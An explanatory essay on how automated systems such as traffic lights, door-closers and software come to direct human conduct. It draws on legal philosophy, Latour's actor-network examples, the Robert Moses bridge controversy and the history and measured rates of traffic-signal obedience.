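# How automated systems acquire authority and why people obey them

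## What does it mean to obey a machine?

Automated systems direct much of what people do every day. Traffic lights control when drivers stop and go, scheduling software assigns shifts, and in a few early cases AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little prompting) give instructions to human staff. Most people comply most of the time, and few ask who made the rule or what gives the device authority over them. Philosophers of law and sociologists developed most of the concepts needed to describe this obedience long before there was software to apply them to, and a traffic light is enough to introduce them.

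Suppose a driver reaches a red light at 3 a.m. The roads are empty and there is no police car in sight. The driver stops, waits a minute, and drives on when the light turns green. Why did the driver wait when nobody gained anything from it?

### Four ways of securing conduct

A town that wants cars to stop at that junction can do this in several ways. It could lower a gate across the road, a physical constraint that works whatever the driver thinks of it. It could fine people who cross, an incentive that leaves each driver to decide whether saving a minute is worth the money. It could put up a sign warning that lorries come fast out of the side road, which gives drivers information to weigh with everything else they know. Or it could issue a directive, a statement or signal that tells someone what to do. When a directive works, drivers follow "stop on red" because they treat it as a rule.

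Real junctions mix these. A red light with a camera above it combines a directive with an incentive, and even a bare red light carries the information that cross traffic probably has a green one. At 3 a.m. little more than the directive remains, because there is no gate, there is almost no chance of a fine, and the driver can already see that the road is clear.

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether a directive is really a separate means of influencing people. On the economic account described in *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025), a legal rule only alters the costs and benefits that a person weighs. On the legal account, it creates an obligation, and people who accept the obligation do not reconsider each time whether to comply. The two accounts have different implications for fines and taxes. A fine is simply a price if the economists are right, but if the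 lawyers are right it should produce more compliance than a tax, because only the fine marks the conduct as forbidden. Judges tend to describe the law as the lawyers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) cites a 1984 English judgment to the effect that nobody can buy the right to disobey the law by paying the penalty.

### Rules as obligations

The best-known defence of the legal account comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart begins with a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. We would say that the victim "was obliged" to pay, but not that he "had an obligation" to. The first phrase is mostly about the victim's beliefs and motives: he expected harm and acted to avoid it. Whether someone has an obligation does not depend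 on what anyone believes or fears. A man may have an obligation to report for military service even if he is rightly sure that he would never be caught for failing to.

Hart was arguing against a theory, associated with the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin, that defined obligation by the chance of suffering punishment. We can say without contradiction that a man had an obligation but ran no risk of punishment because he had bribed the police, which would be impossible if the theory were correct. The driver at 3 a.m. is in much the same position, without the dishonesty, because the risk of punishment has almost vanished but the obligation to stop has not changed.

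For Hart, the difference is the existence of a social rule. A rule requires that people regularly act in a certain way and treat that conduct as a standard for guiding themselves and criticising others. It imposes an obligation when the pressure to conform is insistent, when people think the rule important to social life, and when it may demand something they would rather not do. Hart illustrates the attitude with a traffic signal. An observer who has watched a busy street for some time can say that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, and can treat the light as a natural sign, as clouds are a sign of rain. This is the external point of view. The observer misses the drivers' internal point of view, in which the red light is a signal to stop and a reason for stopping.

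Compliance means doing what a directive says, whatever the motive. An observer at the kerb can count the drivers who stop at a red light, but can't tell from the count whether a driver respects the rule, suspects a hidden camera, or stops out of habit. Hart thought that any society contains both people who accept its rules and people who attend to them only as a sign of possible punishment.

Hart's theory has known weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lone vegetarian in a meat-eating society, who may speak of an obligation that no social practice supports. And if bystanders regularly urged mugging victims to hand over their wallets, that practice would not create an obligation to the mugger. At best, then, Hart explains only obligations where a shared practice is part of the reason for conforming. This limit matters little for traffic signals, because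 a red light means stop only if drivers jointly treat it that way.

### Reasons that do not depend on content

Hart later restated his view in terms of reasons. According to *On Hart's Ways* (Finnis, 2007), by 1982 he had put "content-independent" reasons at the centre of legal authority. A content-independent reason is a reason to do something because someone directed it, whatever they directed. A driver at a red light on a busy afternoon has an excellent reason to stop apart from the rule, because a lorry is coming. If the driver still has a reason to stop at 3 a.m., when no lorry is coming, it has to come mainly from the fact that the light is red.

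The legal philosopher Joseph Raz added that a directive of this kind both counts as a reason and excludes some other reasons, typically convenience and ordinary preference, so that a person who accepts it no longer acts on them. It need not exclude every other reason. *Student opinions differ over running red lights* (Hunt, 2003), a university newspaper article, describes a student who saw no need to run a red light on a 2 a.m. trip for doughnuts, even as the only car waiting, but who would run it to get a roommate with a broken leg to hospital. The rule excludes wanting doughnuts as a reason to run the light, but not the roommate's injury.

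Hoeft and colleagues tested the idea of exclusion in an online experiment with 784 deciders in the United States. Each decider chose between option A, which paid them six tokens, and option B, which paid five. The choice also determined the payment of a passive partner. Deciders did not know which option was better for the partner, but they could find out before choosing, for free in one version and for one cent in another. When the screen showed no request, 32 per cent looked. When it showed a request from the experimenters to pick a particular option, 25 per cent looked, whether that option paid the decider more or less. Among deciders who learned that B would leave both parties worse off, a request to choose B still reduced the likelihood of choosing A by 18 percentage points.

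That last result is fairly similar to waiting on an empty road, because people followed a bare request even though they could see that it helped nobody. But the drop in looking is modest and only just statistically significant, and the study had roughly a 50% chance of detecting a difference between the two kinds of request if one existed. Most people did not look even when nobody had asked them for anything. However, the experimenters gave no reason for the request, threatened no penalty, and reminded participants that they were free to ignore it, so a real law would probably have a stronger effect.

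None of this shows that the reasons are good ones, since a driver can sincerely treat the red light as a reason and be mistaken. Flanigan, in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, argues that people have genuine content-independent reasons to obey the law, and that these sometimes amount to an obligation. Other philosophers doubt it.

### De facto authority and legitimacy

For this reason philosophers separate de facto authority from legitimacy, which ordinary speech doesn't distinguish. A source has de facto authority when people treat its directives as settling what to do, and legitimacy when it has a right to issue them. If a prankster sets up a working traffic signal on a country road and drivers stop at it, the signal has de facto authority but no legitimacy. A properly enacted speed limit that every driver ignores may have legitimacy but no de facto authority.

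"Legitimate authority" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) notes that theorists outside political philosophy often use the term for a body whose authority people generally accept, which political philosophers would call a de facto authority. This usage goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. The encyclopedia's *Political Legitimacy* calls his concept of legitimacy descriptive, in contrast to the normative one. "Perceived legitimacy" is a clearer name for people's belief in a right to command, and the prankster's signal has plenty of it.

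Weber's account also helps to explain how authority could pass to an object. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1922) distinguishes three grounds on which people accept a claim to rule. Under traditional authority they obey a chief personally, and under charismatic authority they obey a leader whose gifts they trust. Under legal authority they owe obedience to "the legally established impersonal order", and officials may command only because that order empowers them, and only within the limits of their office. Drivers therefore stop for a constable directing traffic because of his office, and any other constable would do as well. Weber was writing about officials rather than machines, but once people obey the order instead of the person, a traffic light that the order authorises can replace the constable's signal without much change in what drivers think they are obeying.

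The driver doesn't have to think about it, either. Weber defined "discipline" as the probability that a group will, through habituation, give a command "prompt and automatic obedience". He allowed that people obey for reasons ranging from habit to cool calculation of advantage. But he held that custom, advantage and personal loyalty, even together, are not a reliable basis for a system of command, and that people normally must also believe the system is legitimate.

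### Authority without intention

The legal philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma argues in *The Nature of Authority* (2024) that only self-aware and rational beings can hold authority. Someone who directs others must have ends of their own, be able to work out what others need to do to serve those ends, and communicate it. Himma points out that the word "authority" contains "author". A traffic light intends nothing and is not the author of anything, so by his account it cannot have authority.

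This seems a sound objection to the idea that a lamp might have a right to command, but it does not apply to de facto authority, which is a fact about the people who obey. Hart describes a simple society that carves its rules on a public monument. He says the carving is an important step, but the crucial one is that people acknowledge the inscription as the proper way to settle doubts about the rules. The stone needs no intentions for this. In a passage quoted in *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange about his work, the philosopher John Searle makes the general point that people collectively impose functions on things that could not otherwise perform them, as they do with money. A lamp's red glow is a physical fact, but it means stop because drivers and legislators together maintain that meaning.

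On Himma's view, the driver obeys the people who wrote the traffic code, and the light conveys their message. This is probably the better description of traffic lights. It fits less well when software composes an instruction that no person wrote or foresaw, because people are then following a directive whose author is hard to identify.

Himma also holds that a directive is authoritative only if a threat of sanction backs it. The driver at 3 a.m. does not refute him, because on his view the threat only has to deter enough people for the system to achieve its ends, even if it does not deter this driver. Hart partly agrees, conceding that there would be little point in telling people their obligations if sanctions did not generally follow a breach. They disagree about whether the sanction creates the obligation or only supports it.

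### Quiet delegation

Delegation means handing the task of directing or policing people to another person, an object or a program. A town delegates when it replaces the constable at a crossing with a signal. The delegation is quiet if nobody considers whether the system should give orders, either when the town adopts it or when a driver complies. A council may argue for months about the signal's cost and timing without discussing whether a device should be telling residents to stop. A driver who stops at the signal at 3 a.m. is unlikely to be thinking about whether to accept orders from it. A quiet delegation can still be public, since the signal hangs in full view and anyone can look up the traffic code.

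A driver's silent wait at a red light is evidence of the signal's de facto authority but hardly any evidence of consent, because nobody has put a proposal to the driver. John Locke did hold that people can consent to government tacitly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a board meeting where the chair proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none. For such silence to count, the philosopher A. John Simmons argued, everyone must understand it as consent, it must be clear how and when to give consent, and dissent must not be too harmful to the person dissenting. Lea Brilmayer changed the example so that a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. The board's silence then doesn't commit it to anything, because the window washer had no standing to ask. David Hume objected that refusing can be too dangerous for compliance to count as consent. A man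 carried on board a ship against his will, for example, does not accept the captain's authority by declining to jump into a stormy sea.

Three questions follow, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is how the rule got into the lamp, which is a question of who decided what and how they built it in. The second is why drivers follow the rule. Their motives may have nothing to do with the intentions of the people who installed the lamp, and experiments in which people follow a rule that only costs them money are relevant to this question. The third is whether drivers should follow the rule, which is a moral question. Raz's influential answer is roughly that a directive has authority over people who would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves.

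## How does a rule get built into an object?

After people decide that cars must stop at a junction, someone has to build that rule into a traffic light. *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, by the French sociologist Bruno Latour (1992), is the best-known account of how this happens, and it uses objects even more ordinary than traffic lights. Latour thought that moral rules and social ties were too weak to explain why people behave as well as they do, and that his colleagues were looking for the sources of social order in the wrong place. He compared them to cosmologists who cannot find enough mass in the universe to make their calculations balance. He argued that society's missing mass is in its doors, keys, seat belts and roads.

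### The door-closer

Latour's main example is the door of La Halle aux Cuirs, a building in Paris where a group of historians worked. People who come in on a cold day should shut the door behind them, but many forget. Training every visitor is hopeless. If the historians hire a porter, they have one person to discipline instead of hundreds, but they have to pay him, and even after two reliable months he may fall asleep and leave the door open. A mechanical door-closer needs someone to fit it once and oil it from time to time.

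To find out what an object does, Latour suggests imagining what people would have to do without it. By that test, the door closer does the porter's job, but it also creates some new work for the people who pass through. If the closer is a strong spring, the door slams, so users have to be quick and keep their distance from the person in front. Strangers who haven't learned this, as regular users have, get bloody noses. A hydraulic piston prevents the slamming by storing the energy of each push and releasing it slowly, but users have to push hard enough to load it. Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in unaided, and anyone carrying boxes, often a removal man or other manual worker, struggled.

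A porter would have held the door for all of them. An engineering choice about where the energy should come from kept grandmothers out, and nothing in the story suggests that anyone intended this.

One February day the door-closer stopped working, and somebody posted a handwritten note: "The Groom Is On Strike, For God's Sake, Keep The Door Closed". ("Groom" is a French trade name for a door-closer.) Once the mechanism failed, people had to put the rule back into words, which did not work very well, and Latour found the door open.

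### The seat belt, the speed bump and the Berlin key

At the start of the chapter, Latour is in a bad mood and tries to drive without his seat belt. A red light flashes, then an alarm sounds, and after twenty seconds he gives in and buckles up. He then imagines stricter designs. Engineers could wire the ignition to a sensor in the belt, so that the car would not start until the driver fastened it. If drivers paid mechanics to disconnect the sensor, engineers could design a belt that wraps itself around the driver when the door closes, which a driver could avoid only by driving with the door open. The driver has to notice and act on a warning in the first design but has nothing to do in the last. The belt also fits only bodies of a certain size. Latour's young son was too big for a baby seat and too small for a belt, so Latour bought a padded steel bar for him to hold and no longer had to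 shout as much.

The French call a speed bump a *gendarme couché*, a policeman lying down. Latour places it at one end of a range of ways to slow traffic. At the other end is a disciplined driver who slows down for roadworks unprompted, and in between are signs, flags and people waving flags. Latour once slowed on a motorway for what looked like a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, and realised as he passed that it was a machine. A sign works only if drivers understand it and choose to obey, whether out of respect for the law or concern for other people. They need no such understanding or motive to slow for a bump, since driving over it fast damages their suspension. A bump also slows ambulances, which a police officer would wave through.

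Latour did not think authorities always have to resort to force. Parisian drivers ignored painted lines and parked on kerbs until the city put up heavy blocks, but they usually respected red lights.

His last object is a key from Berlin, where landlords wanted tenants to lock the street door behind them. The key is symmetrical, with two working ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant cannot pull the key back out. To retrieve it, the tenant has to push it through the lock, go inside and turn it again, which locks the door and frees the key. The tenant has to know this trick and, because the key has no hole for a key ring, own a special holder. Visitors have to ring the bell. The system fails if a tenant turns the lock while the door is still ajar, because the bolt then stops the door from closing and anyone can get in.

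These examples are illustrations. Latour did not count how many people shut the door before and after someone fitted the closer, so the chapter shows how an object can take over a policeman's or porter's work, but not how well it does that work.

### Scripts and the people who depart from them

Latour took much of his vocabulary from the sociologist Madeleine Akrich, whose chapter appears in the same book. A script is the behaviour that an object's design assumes or requires of its users. An analyst can write it out as a series of commands, such as "go through quickly, one at a time" for the spring door. This takes some interpretation, but less than one might expect, because people often put scripts into words themselves. Manufacturers write manuals, instructors shout at recruits about rifles, and investigators of a space shuttle explosion recovered tens of thousands of pages of drafts and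 orders.

A script describes the user the designers imagined, and real users may be different. Akrich and Latour call going along with the script "subscription" and departing from it "de-inscription." A salesman who keeps the door open with his foot departs from the script, as does a driver who has the seat-belt sensor disconnected. Designers often respond by changing the object, which is why Latour says that looking at a mechanism alone is like watching half the court during a tennis match. A feature that looks pointless may be there because of something users once did.

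Scripts also vary in strength. *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?* (Longo and Coeckelbergh, 2026) describes a scale by the sociologist Jenny Davis, on which objects may demand or refuse an action, or merely request, encourage, discourage or allow it. The same object can fall at different points on the scale for different people, as when a low bridge allows people in cars through but refuses those on buses.

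### Four steps from decision to object

The Berlin key illustrates the whole process, which has four steps: someone makes a decision, a designer builds it into an object, the object takes over enforcement, and people gradually lose sight of the decision.

Somebody decides that tenants must lock the door, and a locksmith designs a lock to enforce the decision. This always changes the rule somewhat. The rule is to lock the door behind you, but the lock can only hold the key until the tenant turns it to the locked position, which the tenant can do while the door is open. The landlord then installs the lock so that nobody has to stand in the hall reminding people. Over the years, people forget the decision. New tenants learn an odd trick with a key and may never hear that anyone once argued about careless neighbours.

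Comparing a door-closer with a porter helps explain why the rule fades from view. An employer who pays a porter renews the decision every payday and could stop at any time. With a door-closer, the employer can keep the rule in force by doing nothing. Latour adds that when the objects around people fit together well, people need fewer words to get things done, so they have fewer occasions to state a rule and therefore to question it. People tend to notice the rule again when something breaks.

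In practice, the process is less orderly. Users force designers to start again, and some effects skip the first step, as when Latour's nephews were kept outside without anyone having decided that they should be.

### Robert Moses's bridges

Once people forget a decision that was built into an object, it can be very hard to recover, as the most famous case in this field shows. In 1980 the American political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether objects can have politics. Winner (2020) later recalled in *The whale and the reactor* that many social scientists dismissed the question as absurd. His main example was Robert Moses, who built roads, parks and bridges around New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. Winner pointed out in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that some two hundred overpasses on Long Island are strangely low, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. He wrote that Moses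 chose that height deliberately to keep buses off his parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers depended on buses, so the overpasses would keep them away from Jones Beach, the public beach Moses had created, for as long as the structures stood.

Winner took the story from *The Power Broker*, Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the German sociologist Bernward Joerges found that Caro's evidence consisted of two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had ordered bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, described measuring one of the bridges with a yardstick and getting eleven feet. Koppelman measured the height but only inferred the motive, so the claim about what Moses intended depends on Shapiro's word.

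Joerges also argued that the bridges could not have done what Winner said. American parkways already barred buses, lorries and other commercial vehicles, with apparently one exception, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses if he had wanted to. People could reach Long Island's beaches by other roads, and raising the bridges would have cost a great deal. Moses did veto a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges called him a "structural racist" whose policies left race and class relations as they were. But Joerges argued that the power to exclude came from rules about who could use the road, which would have kept buses out whatever the height of the bridges.

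Later measurements weaken Joerges's argument. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, compared 20 bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time. According to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, Moses's bridges were substantially lower. If all these parkways barred buses, the ban cannot explain the difference. The measurements fit Shapiro's testimony but don't prove it, since Moses might have wanted lower bridges because they cost less or looked better.

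Woolgar and Cooper (1999) criticised Joerges in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, treating the bridges instead as an urban legend that no evidence would ever settle. They also printed a bus timetable. According to a message on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, they had discussed publishing it alone as the "shortest definitive refutation ever published". A timetable can show that buses reached the beach, but not what Moses intended. Joerges (1999) replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that he had never claimed to settle Moses's motives either. He doubted that any object's power lies in its physical form, whether or not the story about it is true.

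That seems too strong. *The Public Thing*, an article on the politics of artifacts, accepts that the bridge story is false but keeps the lesson that objects can have political consequences whether or not anyone intends them. Longo and Coeckelbergh cite a simpler example from the philosopher Robert Rosenberger, a bench with armrests that stop homeless people from lying down. The armrests have this effect whatever purpose the council recorded for them. But the bridge story is poor support for the claim that designers regularly build secret policies into physical structures, and it has probably had more influence than two interviews can justify.

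### Technological somnambulism

Winner's broader explanation for why people seldom ask about such things was technological somnambulism, or sleepwalking. According to the course notes *Langdon Winner, Technologies as Forms of Life*, he argued that people "willingly sleepwalk" through changes that remake the conditions of their lives. Technological determinism, by contrast, is the view that technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt. Winner thought this too sweeping because it ignores the choices that arise along the way, which people fail to notice when they sleepwalk.

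Somnambulism differs from the fading of a decision because a sleepwalking town may never have considered the question. The quiet delegation of a junction to a traffic signal often happens this way. Winner's remedy is to treat adopting a technology somewhat like passing a law. Somnambulism is hard to test for, because residents who do not discuss a signal may never have thought about it, or may have thought about it briefly and found nothing to object to.

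### Do objects act?

Latour's way of writing, in which doors discriminate and closers go on strike, annoyed some sociologists. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected in 1992 that objects do not act in the sense that matters to sociology. They also worried that sociologists would lose the independent view of technology that made their subject worth having. Sociologists can study what people say and do about a door-closer, but they have to defer to engineers to report what the closer itself contributes. Collins also saw dangers in Latour's test of imagining the object away, since nobody knows whether the historians would have left the door open without a door-closer or learned to shut it.

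Latour conceded that the test has dangers and said he used it only to outline the argument. On the main point, he replied that he used "actant" for anything that acts, as students of signs and stories do, and that this had nothing to do with the sociologists' contrast between action and mere behaviour. He and his colleague Michel Callon also replied that sociologists should not assume a fixed division between what people do and what things do. Designers redraw that division whenever they move a task from a porter to a piston, and Latour and Callon wanted to study that redrawing.

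Much of this disagreement is about the word "act". Door-closers and the weather both act if acting means only that removing something would change the outcome, but not if it means following a rule that one could misunderstand or refuse. The narrower meaning is more useful for questions of authority, because a speed bump cannot give reasons and it would be silly to blame it. Latour is still right that an account of the people alone would leave out the piston that stopped his grandmother.

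### From hinges to code

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig applied this idea to software with the phrase "code is law". He argued that four things regulate behaviour online: law, markets, social norms and code. Whoever writes the code determines how easily people can protect their privacy or censor one another, much as the builder of a wall determines where people can walk.

In *Regulatory digital artefacts*, Loddo (2025) finds the phrase somewhat misleading because code by itself binds nobody. A program has to run on a physical machine, and an institution has to back it. Predictive policing software, for example, regulates people only because police forces use it. Joerges made a similar point about bridges, and it is easier to accept for software.

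Olimpia Loddo, a legal theorist at the University of Cagliari, builds on the idea of a regulatory artifact, an object or program designed to steer conduct, such as a traffic light, roundabout or speed bump, but not a calculator. Her digital examples include passport gates and the filters that remove posts from social media. She leaves out algorithms that happen to narrow what people read, since nobody designed them to do that. The definition is clear, but it also excludes objects that constrain people without being designed to, such as the piston that kept children out of La Halle aux Cuirs.

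Loddo distinguishes between the purpose of such a system and how it works. A system that protects a restricted area can respond to an intruder by locking the door or by flashing a red light. Two common devices in cars, which can both use a camera to find the lane markings, differ in the same way. When the car drifts, a lane departure warning makes a sound or shakes the steering wheel and leaves the correction to the driver, while a lane keeping aid steers the car itself.

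Software also changes the four steps. A locksmith who wants to alter the rule in a Berlin key has to replace the locks, but a company can alter a program overnight for everyone who uses it. Longo and Coeckelbergh argue that social media algorithms recalibrate constantly, so the old view of a fixed object with fixed politics no longer applies to them. A system of that kind, such as a program that assigns work, may have no single moment of inscription.

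### When breaking the rule becomes impossible

A fine and a physical block can enforce the same rule, and a policeman watching may see no difference. Latour makes this point about seat belts, noting that the belt is on whether the driver buckles up out of habit or because the car will not start otherwise. The difference matters to the driver, however, who can risk a fine but cannot drive a car that will not start.

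Someone who cannot break a rule does not obey it in Hart's sense, because they have no opportunity to treat it as a standard. High compliance with such a rule is not evidence that people accept it, since a wall, for example, stops people whether or not they respect it.

Building a rule into an object also makes exceptions harder to allow. The student who would run a red light to get an injured roommate to hospital can do so because the light doesn't physically stop him, and a policeman or a judge can consider his reasons later. A barrier across the road would stop him unless its designer had foreseen such an emergency. Loddo notes that automated border gates may miss circumstances that a human officer would judge better. Copyright law allows some copying, such as for quotation, but software that blocks all copying also blocks lawful copying.

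When a rule is enforced by punishment, a person accused of breaking it can also argue in court that it is invalid or does not apply. If software prevents the act, there is no offence for a court to hear. Loddo, citing the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, warns that people cannot contest a mechanism that designers have hidden inside a device. They may mistake the rule for a technical limit or a fault.

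Prevention can still be the right choice, especially where the harm is grave and good exceptions are rare. A fine issued after a fatal crash cannot help the driver. A car that will not start until the seat belt is fastened acts before the crash, and it treats all drivers alike, which police officers do not always do. Some people still get around such devices, but disconnecting a sensor takes skill or the money to pay a mechanic, while ignoring a sign takes only nerve.

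Most objects designed to regulate behavior fall well short of making disobedience impossible. A traffic light, for example, cannot physically stop a car. Its designers built in only a signal, and the driver has to brake.

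## How did traffic signals replace police officers, and how far are they obeyed?

London installed the world's first traffic lights near Westminster Bridge in December 1868, and a policeman had to stand beside them to operate them. According to the Library of Congress's *Taking On Traffic*, a leaking gas main made one of the lights explode in its operator's face about a month later, and traffic lights did not reappear for about forty years. They then took over the officer's work in stages.

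### From whistles to timers

In 1913, American police officers directed traffic at dangerous junctions by blowing whistles and waving their arms, but few drivers paid attention, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Brief History of the Stoplight*. More than 4,000 people died in US car crashes that year. James Hoge, an engineer in Cleveland, designed a signal with two lamps, which went into service above Euclid Avenue in 1914. He borrowed the colours red and green from the railways and powered the lamps from the tram lines. An officer in a booth on the pavement still decided who went and when, but he now used a switch to change the lamps, and drivers watched those instead of him.

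Salt Lake City introduced the first linked signals in 1917, and by the late 1920s most US cities had pre-timed systems, in which the lights change at set intervals with no officer present. The timers saved cities the officers' wages, much as Latour's door-closer saved the cost of a porter, but they could not detect traffic. Drivers began waiting at empty junctions at 3 a.m. only after these systems arrived, because an officer in a booth would have seen that the road was clear and changed the light.

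Johannesburg installed its first traffic lights in 1929 to replace officers who directed traffic by hand. South Africans still call them "robots", short for "robotic traffic controller", as Josine Overdevest explains in *When Humans Take Over From Robots* (2025).

In the United States, traffic lights spread to places that didn't need them. By 1930 every major city had at least one, and Ohio's Department of Highways complained that almost every village had put one up, useful or not, out of suggestibility or "a delusion of grandeur". This resembles Winner's sleepwalking, except that the villages badly wanted their lights as a sign of progress.

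Smithsonian Magazine gives traffic signals too much credit for taming the streets. It notes that US motor fatality rates fell by more than half between 1914 and 1930, but signals were only one of many things that changed in those years. The historian Peter Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, puts traffic deaths in the 1920s at well over 210,000, three or four times the toll of the previous decade. If the rate fell while deaths rose, driving must have grown even faster than deaths did.

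### Who decided how long people should wait

An officer with a switch could respond to traffic as it arrived, but a timer required someone to decide in advance how to divide each minute among the people who wanted to cross. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Where was the First Walk/Don't Walk Sign Installed?* reprints several of these decisions from the 1930s.

John Harriss, a former special deputy police commissioner in charge of New York's traffic, tested a signal on Fifth Avenue in 1934 with a cycle of 120 seconds. Traffic had 58 seconds on the avenue and 30 on the cross street, and pedestrians had 20 to walk in any direction. The other 12 seconds separated these periods. A pedestrian who just missed the walking period had to wait about 100 seconds for the next one.

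In Chicago the decision belonged to the city traffic engineer, W. C. Brandes. His 1934 system on Michigan Avenue staggered the signals so that motorists who kept to the right speed could drive through one junction after another without stopping. It also had a "Walk" light, which he timed so that anyone who stepped off the kerb before it went out could reach a safety island before the cars started. When pedestrians complained about having to stand on the island, Brandes replied that their total crossing time was shorter than before.

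According to the National Safety Council, an American accident-prevention body, by 1937 engineers had generally cut the signal cycle to the minimum that would handle the traffic. They switched off the walk light a few seconds before the cars' green ended, because pedestrians need longer to clear a junction. Most cities had also given up separate walking periods like Harriss's, because these made the whole cycle too long. Pedestrians now crossed alongside moving traffic and had to watch for turning cars, but they had a shorter wait.

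Each of these engineering decisions is sensible, but each also gives some people's time priority over others'. The historian Clay McShane (1999) describes traffic control as an attempt to impose social control on "whether to move or be still", and adds that engineers had to control the police as well as drivers and pedestrians. The bias towards vehicles seems to have lasted. Pellecuer and Chusseau argue in *Understanding pedestrian red light violation* that designers of signalised junctions still think mostly about the service drivers receive.

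### Teaching pedestrians to stop

In 1934 people did not agree on what a red light meant. Harriss thought many motorists took it as a sign of danger or a detour, so he put an illuminated hand on his signal to make the order clearer. Many pedestrians also did not accept that anyone could tell them when to cross a street.

According to Norton's history, most city people in 1910 regarded the street as a public space, open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others, and saw fast cars as intruders. Most judges agreed. Pedestrians ignored the crosswalks that cities painted on the road. When police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit them with parasols, and the police relaxed enforcement.

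Many people wanted to control the cars instead. In 1923, 42,000 residents of Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. The device would have left drivers no choice about obeying the limit. Car dealers and motor clubs paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it by a wide margin. Norton argues that the scare convinced the motor industry that it had to change people's idea of what streets were for.

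The industry's most effective tool was the word "jaywalker". A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards to tell pedestrians they were jaywalking. San Francisco's safety campaigners pulled people into mock outdoor courtrooms and lectured them before a crowd, and in a New York parade a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used the word in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone.

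A traffic code that took effect in Los Angeles in January 1925 required downtown pedestrians to keep to crosswalks and obey signals. A commission dominated by motoring interests had hired Miller McClintock, a doctoral student, to draft it. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations explained the rules every night. Police then blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and most went back to the kerb in front of an amused crowd. E. B. Lefferts of the automobile club said that ridicule by fellow citizens worked better than anything else. A year later, a reporter found that pedestrians had learned to obey the signals as vehicles did.

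Hart thought that a social rule requires criticism of people who break it. The club in Los Angeles set out to produce that criticism, and the signals depended on it. Norton concludes that laws and automatic signals were "only adjuncts" to publicity. He also doubts that the campaign fully succeeded, since most pedestrians still crossed wherever they thought it was safe.

The National Safety Council's 1937 report also describes mixed obedience. Signals usually controlled pedestrians successfully in cities with "a large measure of voluntary obedience", but in other cities the general opinion was that nobody could control pedestrians this way. The committee held that unreasonably long waits encouraged disobedience, and that some pedestrians disobeyed by accident because no signal faced them. It gave no counts, but it blamed disobedience partly on the signals, whereas the jaywalking campaigns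 had blamed pedestrians.

### How many people disobey

Americans now obey traffic lights well enough for cities to rely on them, but drivers who run red lights still cause fatal crashes. *A Traffic Prediction-Based Individualized Driver Warning System to Reduce Red Light Violations* (2024) cites insurance-industry figures of 1,109 deaths in red-light-running crashes in 2021 and 1,149 in 2022. Nearly half of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists or people in vehicles hit by a red-light runner. These figures do not show how often drivers disobey the lights, because they do not include the times drivers stopped.

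Researchers have counted cyclists' violations more carefully. *Traffic rule violations by cyclists in the western world* (von Stülpnagel, Huemer and Leonhardt, 2026) reviews 59 studies, 41 of them on red lights. Roadside observers reported violation rates from about 3 per cent to 98 per cent. Surveys are evidently a poor guide to obedience, because many cyclists say they run red lights never, hardly ever or sometimes, which is hard to reconcile with what observers see at many junctions.

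The rate also depends on whom researchers count. Pelé, Bellut and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours*, filmed pedestrians at three crossings in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, all with the same speed limit. They recorded 5,445 crossings, and the share made on red was 41.9 per cent in Strasbourg and 2.1 per cent in Nagoya. Those percentages include people who arrived on green and so had no red light to disobey. Among those who arrived on red, 76.3 per cent crossed anyway in Strasbourg and 5.7 per cent in Nagoya.

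So the same red signal had very different authority in practice in the two cities. Pelé and colleagues attribute the gap to culture, particularly to greater respect for rules and concern about other people's opinions in Japan. They may be right, but a study of seven crossings in two cities cannot separate the effect of culture from the effects of policing, fines or the length of the red light. The study does show that a signal's design alone does not determine how many people obey it.

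### Who else is watching

Lefkowitz, Blake and Mouton (1955) ran the classic experiment on copying. They had an accomplice either cross against an automatic signal or wait for it, and watched what other pedestrians did. More people crossed illegally after the accomplice did so than when he waited or was absent. More pedestrians followed him when he wore high-status clothes (something like a suit, tie and hat) than when he wore low-status ones (dirty trousers and a faded T-shirt), as Gueguen and Pichot (2001) recount in *The Influence of Status on Pedestrians' Failure to Observe a Road-Safety Rule*.

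People who copied the man may have respected him or simply thought he was a good judge of traffic. Farrar (1984), in *To Violate or Not to Violate*, observed 2,219 pedestrians at a "Don't Walk" signal and found that a rule-breaker increased violations, while a person in uniform reduced them. Sigelman and Sigelman (1976), in *Authority and Conformity*, found that a uniform also reduced illegal right turns on red among 726 drivers at junctions in Lubbock, Texas. The light had taken over the officer's task but apparently not all of his authority, although people may have obeyed the uniform only because they feared a ticket.

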